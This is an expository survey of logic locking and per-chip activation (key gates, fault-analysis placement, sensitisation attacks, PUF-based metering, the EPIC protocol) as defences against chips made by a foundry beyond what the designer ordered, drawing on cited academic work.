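# Logic locking and chip activation as defences against foundry overproduction

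## Why a foundry can make chips the designer never ordered

Logic locking is a way of designing a computer chip so that it works correctly only after it receives a secret value, the key. The designer keeps the key, sends the locked design out for manufacture and unlocks the finished chips, a step known as activation. The main aim is to prevent overproduction, in which a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, makes more copies than its customer ordered and sells or uses the surplus. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022), in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, date the idea to 2008 and describe most of the research since as an arms race between attacks and countermeasures.

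Foundries can overproduce chips because few chip companies own factories. An advanced plant costs several billion dollars, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products* (2013). *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, counts roughly 1,350 "fabless" companies, which design chips but have no plant of their own, including Qualcomm and Broadcom. It names TSMC and Samsung among the foundries that serve them.

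### From specification to netlist

A chip begins as a written specification. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages that follow and who holds the design at each one. Engineers write code in a hardware description language to define how data moves between the chip's storage elements, and they often buy ready-made blocks from other firms. Software then translates the code into a netlist, which lists all the chip's logic gates and the wires between them. Some designers do all of this in-house, while others give the code or the netlist to an external design house, which becomes the first outsider to see the whole design.

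A logic gate is a small circuit that takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and puts out one bit. An AND gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate gives 1 when the two inputs differ. A truth table lists the output for every possible input:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
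| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two other gates are common in the locking literature. An inverter flips a single bit, and an XNOR gate is an XOR gate followed by an inverter, so it outputs 1 when its inputs agree. XOR is useful for locks because input B controls whether the gate flips input A. The output is A when B is 0 and A flipped when B is 1.

Whole circuits have truth tables too. For example, the circuit (A AND B) XOR C has three inputs, so its table has eight rows. The row A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 gives 1. Each further input doubles the number of rows, so a circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ rows. A circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion, too many for anyone to test them all. Different netlists can also share one truth table, so someone who knows everything a circuit does still may not know how its designer built it.

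### From layout file to sale

A netlist has no geometry. In the next step, placement and routing, software fixes the position of every transistor and the path of every wire and writes the result to a layout file, usually in GDSII format. The designer or the design house does this work. Design houses commonly add test circuitry at the same time, including scan chains, which let a tester read the bits stored inside the chip while it runs.

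The foundry receives a layout file, which contains only shapes. Those shapes determine the gates and wires, and Chakraborty and colleagues assume that a foundry can extract the netlist from them.

Chip manufacturing starts with the mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. In 2013, the Semiconductor Industry Association put the price of a set for an advanced chip at more than a million dollars. The foundry builds up the layers on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, until it holds hundreds or thousands of identical chips. The foundry uses the same mask set for every wafer of that design. The customer pays for the masks, but they stay at the foundry.

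Next, in packaging, workers saw the wafer apart, mount each chip, connect it to metal terminals and seal it, in plants that cost far less than the foundry's own. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that the foundry often offers this service too. Automatic equipment then runs each chip through a test program that the designer's engineers may have spent months writing. It rejects the chips that fail and sometimes sorts the rest into performance grades, and a laser marks each good chip with the designer's logo and part number. Whoever runs the tests therefore has finished chips and the means to tell which ones work.

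From there the chips pass to distributors, device makers and end users, who have only the finished chips. A finished chip is still useful to a determined copyist, because specialist firms will strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the netlist from the pictures.

### Why the designer cannot count the copies

The foundry has the layout, the masks, the production line and often the test program. To make a thousand extra chips, it needs only more wafers and more time on its own machines. In *Hardware Metering*, a survey of ways to track chips after manufacture, Koushanfar calls the relationship asymmetric because the foundry can see the design but the designer can't see how many chips the foundry makes. Since the masks already exist, the added cost of making extra chips is negligible compared with what the customer spent on the design.

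The designer can count the chips it receives but not the wafers the foundry processed. Even with an accurate wafer count, it could not verify how many working chips were made, because some chips on every wafer fail and the foundry or test house reports how many. If either one reports a good chip as a failure, the designer cannot tell from the records.

Serial numbers do not reliably expose surplus chips. A foundry can print the same number on two packages or write it into the memory of two chips, as Koushanfar points out, and it can also reproduce identifiers stored in burned fuses. A surplus chip is made from the same masks as an ordered one and has the same circuit, so a buyer who examines it will find nothing wrong. Koushanfar judges existing contracts insufficient to protect the designer fully. A contract can forbid overproduction, but no one can enforce it until someone notices the breach.

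Logic locking is meant to let the designer control the number of working chips without knowing how many the foundry made. This works if every chip leaves the production line unusable and only the designer can activate it.

### What the attacker is supposed to have

A lock's security depends on what the attacker has, and most of the literature shares one set of assumptions. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the attacker has the locked netlist, which a foundry gets from the layout file and an end user gets by taking a chip apart. They also assume the attacker has an unlocked chip, bought on the open market, and can apply any inputs to it and observe the correct outputs. The literature calls such a chip an oracle.

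*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) adds that the attacker knows which locking method the designer used and can identify the key inputs in the netlist, so only the key's value is secret. It treats the designer's staff and software as trustworthy, but not the foundry, the test facility or the end user.

An attacker is less certain to have an unlocked chip than the netlist. They may have to wait until the product goes on sale or find an insider where chips are activated. Engels and colleagues observe that getting an unlocked chip can be close to impossible for military hardware. But if the designer activates chips remotely while they are still at the foundry, the foundry has unlocked chips from the first day. Because access to unlocked chips varies, the literature treats attacks that need one separately from attacks that need only the netlist.

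Under the standard model, the attacker also may not open a chip and read the key off its wires. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that this straightforward attack would defeat logic locking. They exclude it because, they argue, tamper-proof memories and protective shields exist, and a chip whose secrets can be read by probing has wider security problems. Knechtel and colleagues are more guarded and describe secure tamper-proof memory as still under research and development.

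Engels and colleagues reject the restriction outright when the attacker is the foundry, the main suspect in overproduction. A modern foundry owns failure-analysis equipment that can read signals inside a working chip, as well as tools for altering masks. The restriction is hard to justify when the attacker built the chip, though it might be fair for an ordinary customer with a laptop. Most published claims that a lock is secure nevertheless rest on it.

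### Extra copies and stolen designs

Researchers often promise that locking will prevent "piracy", which can mean either making and selling surplus chips or stealing the design by working out how the circuit functions in order to reuse or imitate it. Engels and colleagues complain that authors often don't make clear which of the two their scheme should stop, and the difference changes what counts as a successful attack.

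An overproducing foundry needs a way to make its surplus copies work, preferably with the masks it already has, but it does not need to understand the chip. A design thief needs a netlist with the lock removed, and may not care whether any existing chip works. To manufacture chips from that netlist, the thief must pay for new masks, a cost the overproducing foundry avoids.

In most schemes, the locked logic needs the same key in every chip of a design, called the common key. Someone who learns it can reconstruct the original circuit from the locked netlist. But some schemes add a stage in which each chip accepts only a value prepared for that chip, so the common key may not be enough to activate surplus copies. Engels and colleagues note that well-known attacks were declared successful once they recovered the common key, even though they didn't deal with this extra stage. A lock could control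 chip numbers by preventing overproduction even if it hid nothing about the design.

### Protections that leave the foundry free

Locking has several older or rival alternatives, but most of them do not prevent a foundry from making extra chips. Watermarking embeds the designer's signature in the design, which helps to prove ownership in a dispute, but every chip from the same masks carries the same mark, so a surplus copy looks like any other. Camouflaging uses gates that look alike under a microscope so that a customer who takes the chip apart cannot read the circuit. The foundry has to know what each gate is to make it, so Knechtel and colleagues list the foundry as a trusted party.

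Split manufacturing constrains a foundry by dividing the work between two plants. The first makes the transistors and the second adds the wiring that connects them, so the first has only largely unconnected gates and cannot finish a working chip by itself. The designer then needs a second plant that it trusts. Knechtel and colleagues think this is practical because the wiring stage is much less demanding than the transistor stage.

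Passive metering gives each chip an identity that the designer can check later. In their comparison of protections, Chakraborty and colleagues mark it as no defence against a foundry. Koushanfar says that if the identity comes from random manufacturing differences, which no one can copy, the designer can identify a surplus chip by its absence from the register. Both can be right, because the register can expose an extra chip only if somebody tests it. The chip works in the meantime, and a buyer who knows it is illicit has no reason to submit it. Among the five techniques, Chakraborty and colleagues credit only locking with protection against every untrusted party in the chain, from block vendors to end users, though that verdict depends on the standard assumptions about the attacker.

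### How often foundries overproduce

There is very little direct evidence of overproduction. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) lists overproduced chips as one of six kinds of counterfeit, alongside recycled, re-marked, cloned and defective parts and parts with forged documents. This classification doesn't show how often overproduction happens.

The most useful numbers are old and come from the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), for which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 387 companies and organisations in the American electronics supply chain about the years 2005 to 2008. Of these, 152 had come across counterfeits, and the incidents they reported rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008. The questionnaire listed "unauthorized overrun" as one of nine types of counterfeit, but so few respondents reported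 it that the Bureau left it off its charts and mentioned it in a footnote. Among microchips, the most common type was used parts re-marked as a higher grade. The Semiconductor Industry Association likewise describes most counterfeits as re-marked parts, often salvaged from electronic waste, and the lecture slides *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) attribute most incidents to recycled and re-marked chips.

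Overproduction may be rare, but the survey gives some reason to think it is hard to detect. In 2008, counterfeits were most often discovered because customers returned parts as defective or because parts performed badly, which together accounted for 2,377 incidents. Odd markings and poor physical condition exposed many more. A surplus chip made from the genuine masks, then tested and marked on the genuine line, would show none of these signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found record-keeping so poor that it thought its figures probably understated counterfeiting in general.

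Recent data reveal little about overproduction. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 suspect or substandard parts reported during the year to ERAI, a company that collects such reports from the electronics industry. It separates suspected counterfeits from parts that only fail to meet specification, but has no category for overproduced parts. Original manufacturers, which are best placed to notice more of their parts on sale than they ordered, supplied only about 4% of the reports. Omnetics, a connector maker, did learn that distributors based in China were offering more of its products than it had made. But connectors are not chips, and the excess may have been imitations or stock that the distributors never had.

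One objection is that large foundries would not overproduce, because their business depends on customers trusting them with designs, and a single proven case could cost them more in lost contracts than the surplus chips would bring in. Engels and colleagues accept this but reply that many smaller foundries take on low-volume and prototype work. They add that more than a decade of research on locking suggests that protection is welcome. The argument from research is weak, since researchers can study a threat at length even if it seldom occurs, and Engels and colleagues admit that academics have little insight into what companies want. The point about smaller foundries is sound for the chips they can make. But only a few plants can manufacture the most advanced designs, so concern about those designs has to rest on something other than an obscure foundry with little to lose, such as employees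 acting on their own or a government pressuring the company.

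## How key gates lock a circuit

A locked circuit receives its key through extra inputs. Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, define locking formally. A locking scheme is a procedure, Lock, that takes an original circuit C and returns a locked circuit L together with a key K. The scheme is correct if

L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X.

The Lock procedure may make random choices, so locking the same circuit twice can give different results. It returns the key instead of taking it as an input because in some schemes the correct key depends on the circuit.

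This condition covers only the right key, so a circuit whose key inputs had no effect would satisfy it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014), whose title is an older name for logic locking, therefore also requires that a wrong key produce wrong outputs and that an attacker be unable to find the right key.

Key gates are meant to mix the key into the circuit's computation, so that there is no separate check to remove. A chip could instead compare the key with a stored value and stay off if the two differ. Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation* that such a check would stop a customer from activating a chip but would leave the original circuit readable in the layout.

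### A circuit with two key bits

Take a circuit with three inputs, y = (a AND b) OR c. To lock it, the designer adds one XOR gate after the AND gate and another at the output:

t = (a AND b) XOR k1

y = (t OR c) XOR k2

The correct key, written k1k2, is 00, which makes neither XOR gate flip its signal. The table gives y under all four keys.

| a b c | Key 00 (correct) | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
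|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Key 01 makes every output wrong, which is useless as protection because anyone could add an inverter and have a working circuit. Key 10 flips the result of the AND gate, but when c is 1 the OR gate gives 1 whatever t is, so the error disappears. Under key 11 both key gates flip their signals, and when c is 0 the two flips cancel. A wrong key bit can therefore leave the output correct on a given input, either because a later gate blocks the error or because another wrong bit undoes it.

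### Random placement

EPIC, a 2008 scheme by Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, put XOR and XNOR gates at random places in the netlist and introduced a protocol for activating chips. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the only restriction on placement was that the circuit still had to meet its timing limits. According to Shamsi and colleagues, Roy and colleagues argued that the lock was secure because finding the key meant solving a kind of logical formula that becomes intractable as the key grows.

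An attacker who recognises a bare key gate can work out its key bit, because an XOR gate needs a 0 and an XNOR gate needs a 1. The two XOR gates in the example therefore reveal the key 00. Designers hide the bit by adding inverters. An inverter after the key gate reverses the bit it needs, so an XOR gate then needs a 1 and an XNOR gate a 0. Design software then shifts these inverters through neighbouring gates, where they mix with the many inverters already in the circuit, and the attacker should no longer be able to tell which ones belong to the lock.

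Random placement also left many outputs correct under a wrong key. The Air Force Research Laboratory put one XOR key gate into a small test circuit with five inputs, and with the wrong key the circuit still gave the right answer for at least 20 of the 32 possible input combinations. In S9234, a larger benchmark circuit, 118 randomly placed key gates corrupted only 14% of the output bits.

### Why about half the output bits should be wrong

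A foundry can sell a chip that is only slightly faulty, so a lock against overproduction needs high output corruption, meaning that a wrong key gives a wrong output on a large share of inputs. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives the example of a processor that gets just two or three instructions wrong. Its user could recompile programs to avoid those instructions.

The same researchers, Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran, also looked at how many output bits are wrong at once, a count known as the Hamming distance. Suppose the attacker knows that Q of a circuit's N output bits are wrong but not which ones. The number of possibilities is

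N! / (Q! × (N − Q)!).

If a circuit has 128 output bits and a wrong key corrupts none or all of them, there is only one possible set of wrong bits. If it corrupts one bit, there are 128 possible sets, and if it corrupts 64, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷, the most for any number of wrong bits. This is why the usual target is for a wrong key to corrupt half the output bits.

The argument for making wrong keys fail on many inputs applies to an attacker who tries to repair the outputs. This design does not protect against an attacker who searches for the key, and may even help them, because those keys are easy to rule out by comparison with an unlocked chip.

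### Placement by fault analysis

Test engineers were already familiar with errors that never reach an output. They look for manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and can detect one only with a test input that makes the fault change an output. A wrong key bit acts like such a fault. If the wire should carry a 1, the XOR gate turns it into a 0, as though the wire were stuck at 0.

Karri and his co-authors therefore used fault-simulation software to choose where the key gates should go. They applied 1,000 random inputs and scored each wire by the formula

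fault impact = P0 × O0 + P1 × O1.

Here P0 is the number of inputs on which a stuck-at-0 fault changes any output, and O0 is the total number of output bits it changes. P1 and O1 are the same counts for a stuck-at-1 fault. In the five-input test circuit, the best wire scored 157,279 and the worst 10,946. The method puts a key gate on the best wire, gives that gate a random wrong key bit and scores all the wires again, so that later choices account for errors that cancel each other out.

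On the S9234 benchmark, 39 key gates placed by fault analysis corrupted 50% of the output bits. On C432, a smaller benchmark, both methods reached 50%, but random placement needed 110 key gates and fault analysis needed 16. The Air Force Research Laboratory also locked control units from OpenSPARC, an openly published processor design. Fault analysis corrupted 38% to 49% of the output bits in these units, compared with 12% to 29% for random placement. Fault analysis does not guarantee 50% corruption on any particular circuit, and it is slow, taking two hours on one benchmark.

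### Multiplexers and look-up tables

A multiplexer can also serve as a key gate, in place of an XOR or XNOR gate. It passes on one of two data inputs, and a third input selects which. The designer connects the key bit to the selecting input, the true wire to one data input and an unrelated wire to the other. Since either data input can carry the true wire, the type of gate does not reveal the key bit, and the designer does not need to add inverters to disguise it.

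A wrong key bit changes nothing when the two wires carry the same value, so the designer has to find a false wire whose value usually differs from that of the true one. The false wire also must not create a loop, because ordinary logic rarely contains loops and the attacker would spot the decoy. On S9234, the Air Force Research Laboratory reached 43% corruption with 92 multiplexers placed by fault analysis, and 11% with random placement.

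Designers can hide more with a look-up table, a small memory that holds a gate's truth table and whose contents serve as the key. If a look-up table replaced the AND gate in the example, the four correct key bits would be 0001, the output column for AND, and the other 15 settings would produce other functions. The foundry could see that the table combines a and b but not how. Chakraborty and colleagues report that designers can place these tables so that wrong keys corrupt about half the output bits. The Air Force Research Laboratory objected that adding memory elements to the logic slows the circuit considerably.

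### The sensitisation attack

In 2012 Rajendran and colleagues showed that someone with the locked netlist and an unlocked chip could often recover the key one bit at a time. The attacker searches the netlist for an input that makes an output depend on only one key bit, which testers call sensitising the output to that bit. The attacker then applies the input to the unlocked chip and infers the bit from that output.

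The two-bit example falls in two steps:

1. The attacker sets c to 1. The OR gate now gives 1 whatever k1 is, so y = 1 XOR k2. The unlocked chip outputs 1, which means that k2 is 0.
2. The attacker sets a, b and c to 0, which makes y = k1 XOR k2. The chip outputs 0 and k2 is already known to be 0, so k1 is 0 as well.

The order matters because the second input alone would show only that the two bits are equal. *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) describes the attacker's effort as growing in proportion to key length. If each bit of a 64-bit key can reach an output separately, the attacker needs about 64 queries, while trying every key would take up to 2⁶⁴ attempts.

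Shamsi and colleagues note that the attack assumes the attacker can reach all the storage elements around the locked logic in an unlocked chip, including any deep inside it. A scan chain provides this access. The Air Force Research Laboratory thought designers could block it by disabling the scan port after testing. But Shamsi and colleagues describe later attacks that succeeded on large benchmarks without full access, although they ran much more slowly.

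### Strong logic locking

Rajendran and colleagues proposed a remedy together with the attack. In strong logic locking, the designer puts key gates where they interfere with each other. Consider

z = (p XOR k1) AND (q XOR k2).

For k1 to affect z, the other input of the AND gate must be 1. The attacker can choose q, but without k2 they do not know which value of q produces that 1. Likewise, they cannot make k2 affect z reliably without knowing k1. Chakraborty and colleagues call such key bits pairwise secure. The attacker has to try combinations of p and q until z becomes 1. If n key bits meet in this way, only one of the 2ⁿ input combinations gives a 1.

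To apply the idea to a whole netlist, the designer draws a graph in which each key gate is a point and a line joins any two gates that interfere. The designer then tries to position the key gates so that each is joined to every other.

Interference stops an attacker who can solve for only one unknown bit at a time, but not the SAT attack, which works with many unknown key bits at once. It also does not stop fault injection, in which the attacker deliberately causes errors inside a working chip. *AFIA* (2022) shows that fault injection can recover n interfering key bits with at most n test inputs, where sensitisation might need 2ⁿ. However, fault injection requires more than the ability to apply inputs and read outputs.

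### Cost in area, power and delay

Key gates take up silicon and use power, and a key gate on the circuit's slowest path lowers the speed at which the chip can run. Pearce (2026), in *Piracy and Security*, a university lecture, gives these increases for circuits with 64 key gates:

| Placement | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.6% | 45.0% | 15.1% |
| Strong logic locking | 32.2% | 59.2% | 17.2% |

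The Air Force Research Laboratory reports far lower overhead for large circuits. Placing key gates by fault analysis added less than 5% to designs of more than 3,000 gates, but the overhead was very high for those with fewer than 2,000. Size probably explains most of the gap between these figures and Pearce's, because a few dozen extra gates are a large addition to a tiny benchmark and a negligible one to a large design. A company can also lock only the control units, which the laboratory puts at about 1% of a processor, so that the overhead for the whole chip is negligible.

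Multiplexers add more overhead than XOR gates. When the researchers capped the added delay at 5%, they could not add even one multiplexer to some designs. All the laboratory's figures are estimates from design software, not measurements on manufactured chips. They cover only the locked logic, so the protected key memory and any activation circuitry would add to them.

### Why a long key may protect little

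Each extra key bit in a good cipher roughly doubles the attacker's work, because no known method is much better than trying every key. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the same reasoning to logic locking and expected longer keys to make the search harder. This holds if the attacker can only guess, but the researchers acknowledged that showing this would take a separate proof for every design, which they considered impractical.

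Poorly placed key gates can waste most of a long key. If two XOR key gates follow each other on one wire, the output depends only on whether their key bits are equal, so half of the possible keys work. A hundred such gates in a row protect the circuit no better than one. Pearce observes that fault analysis tends to place key gates close together and mostly back to back, so this is a practical concern.

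An attacker can also split some long keys into shorter ones and search for each separately. Each output depends only on the gates that feed it, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that few of those may be key gates if the key gates were placed randomly or by fault analysis. Suppose a 64-bit key divides evenly among eight outputs, with no key bit affecting more than one of them. The attacker can then search for eight 8-bit keys, a total of 2,048 possibilities.

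A locked circuit can have high output corruption and still have a key that is easy to guess. The Air Force Research Laboratory reached its target of 50% output corruption on the S838 benchmark with two key gates, but an attacker can find a two-bit key in at most four attempts.

An attacker may not need the correct key. Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Late Breaking Results*, searched for several keys, possibly all wrong, that together reproduce the original circuit, and cut the running time of a conventional attack by up to 99.6%. In the two-bit example, key 10 gives the right output whenever c is 1 and key 11 does so whenever c is 0, so a circuit that switches between them according to c is always right. This method is more useful to a design thief, who can build the switch into a new chip, than to an overproducing foundry, which would have to change the key inside each finished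 chip as the inputs changed.

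## How each chip is activated separately

If all chips share the same key, one leak unlocks every copy. If the designer sent the key to the foundry to activate the ordered chips, the foundry could also use it to activate surplus ones. Activating the chips elsewhere does not remove the weakness. Koushanfar considers chips that leave the foundry with a small programmable part blank, which the designer fills in at its own site. Anyone who obtains one finished chip can copy the contents of that part into others.

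Designers can instead build each chip to need a different value, called the chip key. A foundry that learns one chip's key can activate only that chip, and the designer controls the number of working chips through the number of keys it issues. Koushanfar calls this active metering, because the designer can enable or disable chips instead of only keeping a register of them.

### Where a chip gets its identity

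Since the masks are the same for every chip, any difference between chips must come from something the masks do not fix. One source is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a value specific to each chip. Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (2007) uses pairs of gates in which each gate's output feeds the other's input. Both outputs start at 0. When the clock releases them, only one can rise to 1, and a slight, unplanned mismatch between the transistors determines which. Each pair supplies one bit of the chip's identity.

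The inventors of this circuit reported that 96% of the bits were stable. At that rate, a 128-bit identity would contain about five bits that might change with temperature, noise or age. One changed bit can make a chip key fail, so the chip needs an error-correcting code, which uses extra bits to restore the original value. *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (Koushanfar, 2012) describes a version in which the designer computes these bits and sends them with the chip key.

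The other source is a random number generator that samples electrical noise. It gives a new value each time, so the chip must burn the first one into fuses and use it from then on. The stored value is stable, but an attacker may be able to read it, or interfere while the chip is writing it.

### Extra states in the controller

A chip's controller moves through a set of states, such as waiting for data or starting a calculation. The current state and the inputs determine the next state. Flip-flops, which store one bit each, hold the current state as a binary number. k flip-flops can represent up to 2ᵏ states, which is usually more than the controller needs.

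Alkabani and Koushanfar turn the spare numbers into added states that do no useful work. In their small example, a controller with five original states gains 27 added ones, for a total of 32 in five flip-flops. The PUF sets the flip-flops when the chip powers up, so the chip starts in an unpredictable state, almost always an added one. It works only after it reaches the reset state, where the original controller begins. Activation then takes four steps:

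1. The foundry switches on a new chip and reads its flip-flops through the scan chain.
2. It sends the reading to the designer.
3. The designer, who has a map of all the states, finds a route from that state to the reset state. The inputs that steer the controller along the route are the chip key.
4. The foundry stores the chip key in the chip's permanent memory, and the chip replays it every time it starts.

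For instance, a chip that powers up in state 19 might need the inputs 01, 11 and 00 to pass through states 28 and 7 and reach state 0. The same inputs would normally take a chip that powers up in state 12 to a different state.

The number of flip-flops has to be large for two reasons. If the controller has m original states, a chip has a chance of m / 2ᵏ of starting in one of them, already unlocked. With 100 original states and 30 flip-flops, this is less than one in ten million. The designer also needs the chips to start in different states, because a key issued for one chip would open any other with the same starting state. For d chips, the probability that no two match is roughly

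exp(−d² / (2 × 2ᵏ)).

Thirty flip-flops are far too few to give each of a million chips its own starting state, because about 465 pairs would share one. It takes 59 flip-flops to bring the chance of even one matching pair below one in a million.

A foundry could also look for matches on purpose. Alkabani and Koushanfar describe a foundry that reports only chips with similar starting states, collects their keys and tries those keys on unreported chips. They think this would be expensive, since only a small share of the chips made would be similar enough. To counter it, they propose that the designer estimate how much the reported chips vary and stop issuing keys if they look too alike.

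### Black holes and disabling

An attacker without the map can try random inputs until the chip reaches the reset state. Alkabani and Koushanfar simulated this, stopping each attempt after a million guesses. The attacker needed about 74,000 to 83,000 guesses on average with 12 added flip-flops, and about 560,000 to 610,000 with 15. These test cases are small, as 12 flip-flops give only 4,096 states. Alkabani and Koushanfar expect an industrial design to add at least 100 flip-flops.

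They also propose black holes, groups of states with no way out. An attacker who guesses is likely to enter one, while the designer's route avoids them. A single black hole raised the average for 12 flip-flops to at least 998,000 guesses, meaning almost every attempt hit the limit. Extra logic keeps chips from starting in a black hole. The designer can also make a chip stay in the black hole even after it is switched off and on again.

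Black holes allow the designer to disable a chip after it has been sold. The designer adds a transition from the working states to a black hole, triggered by an event such as a command over the internet or too many wrong inputs. In a variant with a trapdoor, a long sequence known only to the designer makes the chip work again.

This protection depends on the foundry not recovering the map. Koushanfar assumes that the foundry has the netlist but not the designer's higher-level description of the states. But the netlist determines every transition, so anyone who has it can simulate what a given input does in a given state. The attacker still has to search for a route, which is hard only if there are enormously many states. The map is also the same for all chips, so a leaked map would be as damaging as a leaked common key.

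A foundry could also copy the state of an unlocked chip. With invasive tools, it could force a surplus chip's flip-flops into the starting state of a chip it has a key for and replay that key, or force them straight into the reset state. To counter this, Alkabani and Koushanfar build several versions of the original controller into the chip, and the PUF determines which one works. A reset state copied from one chip may then be useless in another. A mask edit that gave every chip the same identity would defeat this scheme and any other that relies on differences between chips.

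The added states have little overhead in a large design. Twelve extra flip-flops increased the area of the largest benchmark circuit by about 0.6% and its power use by about 1%, with no added delay. In a benchmark that originally had 14 flip-flops, they increased the area by 86%.

### Locks that check during operation

Once a chip has passed through the added states, that lock has no further effect until the chip next starts. *Remote Activation of ICs for Piracy Prevention and Digital Right Management* (Alkabani, Koushanfar and Potkonjak, 2007) describes a lock placed among the working states instead. The design includes several copies of a state that the controller visits in normal use. The PUF determines which copy a chip enters, and the chip can leave it only with the right key bits.

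In their example, the PUF gives 0011 and there are four copies of the state. The first two bits, 00, send the chip to one copy, whose exit requires the input 01. The chip forms this input by XORing the other two PUF bits, 11, with two key bits. Since 11 XOR 10 = 01, the key is 10. A chip with a different PUF value would enter another copy or need different key bits.

This ties the key to everything the chip does afterwards, but it adds more to the circuit's size. Adding six states enlarged ten benchmark controllers by an average of 78% when the researchers copied the states with the fewest outgoing transitions, and by 138% when they chose states at random. The percentage increase for a whole chip would be much smaller.

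### EPIC and the encrypted common key

EPIC, the 2008 scheme that placed key gates at random, uses a common key for all chips but never sends it unencrypted. It relies on RSA, a form of public-key cryptography in which each party has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

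Koushanfar's survey and Tehranipoor's lecture slides on metering (2018) describe the sequence:

1. The designer creates a master key pair and builds the public half into the chip design. The private half never leaves the designer.
2. The designer picks the common key at random and adds the key gates.
3. On first power-up, each finished chip generates its own RSA key pair from random noise and burns it into fuses.
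4. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer, with a signature to show who sent it.
5. The designer encrypts the common key with the chip's public key, signs the result with the private master key and returns it. This is the chip key.
6. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the common key and applies it to the key gates.

Small numbers show how the last two steps fit together, though real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. Suppose the common key is 4. Applying the chip's public key means cubing a number and taking the remainder after division by 33, written "mod 33". Applying its private key means taking the 7th power, also mod 33. The designer's master keys work mod 55, with the 27th power for signing and the cube for checking.

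- The designer encrypts: 4³ mod 33 = 31.
- The designer signs: 31²⁷ mod 55 = 26.
- The chip checks the signature: 26³ mod 55 = 31.
- The chip decrypts: 31⁷ mod 33 = 4.

The foundry sees only 26. Another chip has a different private key and would turn 26 into a wrong common key.

### The flaw in the protocol

Koushanfar recounts that Maes, Schellekens and colleagues (2009) found EPIC vulnerable if the designer encrypts and signs in the wrong order. They also analysed a related scheme by EPIC's inventors and proposed more secure versions of both. *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* (2014), by Plaza and Markov, describes the problem more mildly, as an ambiguity in the 2008 EPIC paper, which Markov co-wrote.

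If the designer signs the common key first and then encrypts the signed value for each chip, the signed value is the same for every chip. A foundry could create an RSA key pair on an ordinary computer, submit the public key as though it came from a chip, and decrypt the reply. It would then hold the common key with a valid signature, which it could encrypt for any number of surplus chips.

*Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2010) settled that encryption comes first and signing second, so the signature covers a message that only one chip can use. The fake key pair would still reveal the common key, but the foundry could not produce a signed message for any other chip. The repaired protocol can thus control how many chips are activated even after the common key leaks.

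This protection holds because an EPIC chip has no input for the bare common key. Plaza and Markov argue that to use a leaked one, a foundry would have to alter the masks so that the key reaches the key gates directly, which takes expertise and equipment. This makes an attack harder, but a foundry is the attacker most likely to have that expertise and equipment.

### A protocol without a common key

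A related scheme scrambles a chip's bus, the shared wiring over which its blocks exchange data. *Active IC Metering Protocol Security Revisited and Enhanced with Oblivious Transfer*, by Roy, Hashemi and colleagues, describes the version that Maes and colleagues proposed. It relies on Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties arrive at a shared secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

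The designer and the chip both know a prime number p and a base g. The designer picks a secret number a, and the chip generates a secret number b. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the designer sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4 and the chip sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The designer computes 10⁴ mod 23 and the chip computes 4³ mod 23, and both get 18. The chip derives its scrambling key from this value, and the designer can compute the same key. If the numbers are large enough, the foundry cannot compute the key from the two values exchanged. Each chip has its own b and therefore its own scrambling key.

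The weak point is b, which the chip generates and stores. Roy, Hashemi and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal it or use fault injection to force it to a trivial value such as all 1s. If a foundry forced the same value on every chip, all the chips would share one scrambling key. They propose that the designer supply b through oblivious transfer, in which the designer offers two secret numbers and the chip receives one without the designer learning which. The designer can still compute the scrambling key that each number would produce and check that the chip's key is one of the two. They assume that the foundry cannot change the masks because new ones would cost too much.

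### The testing problem

A locked chip produces wrong outputs, so it fails an ordinary factory test. In both EPIC and the added-state schemes, the foundry therefore activates chips before testing them. This gives the foundry early access to unlocked chips. It also makes the count less reliable, because the designer must rely on the foundry to report how many of them work.

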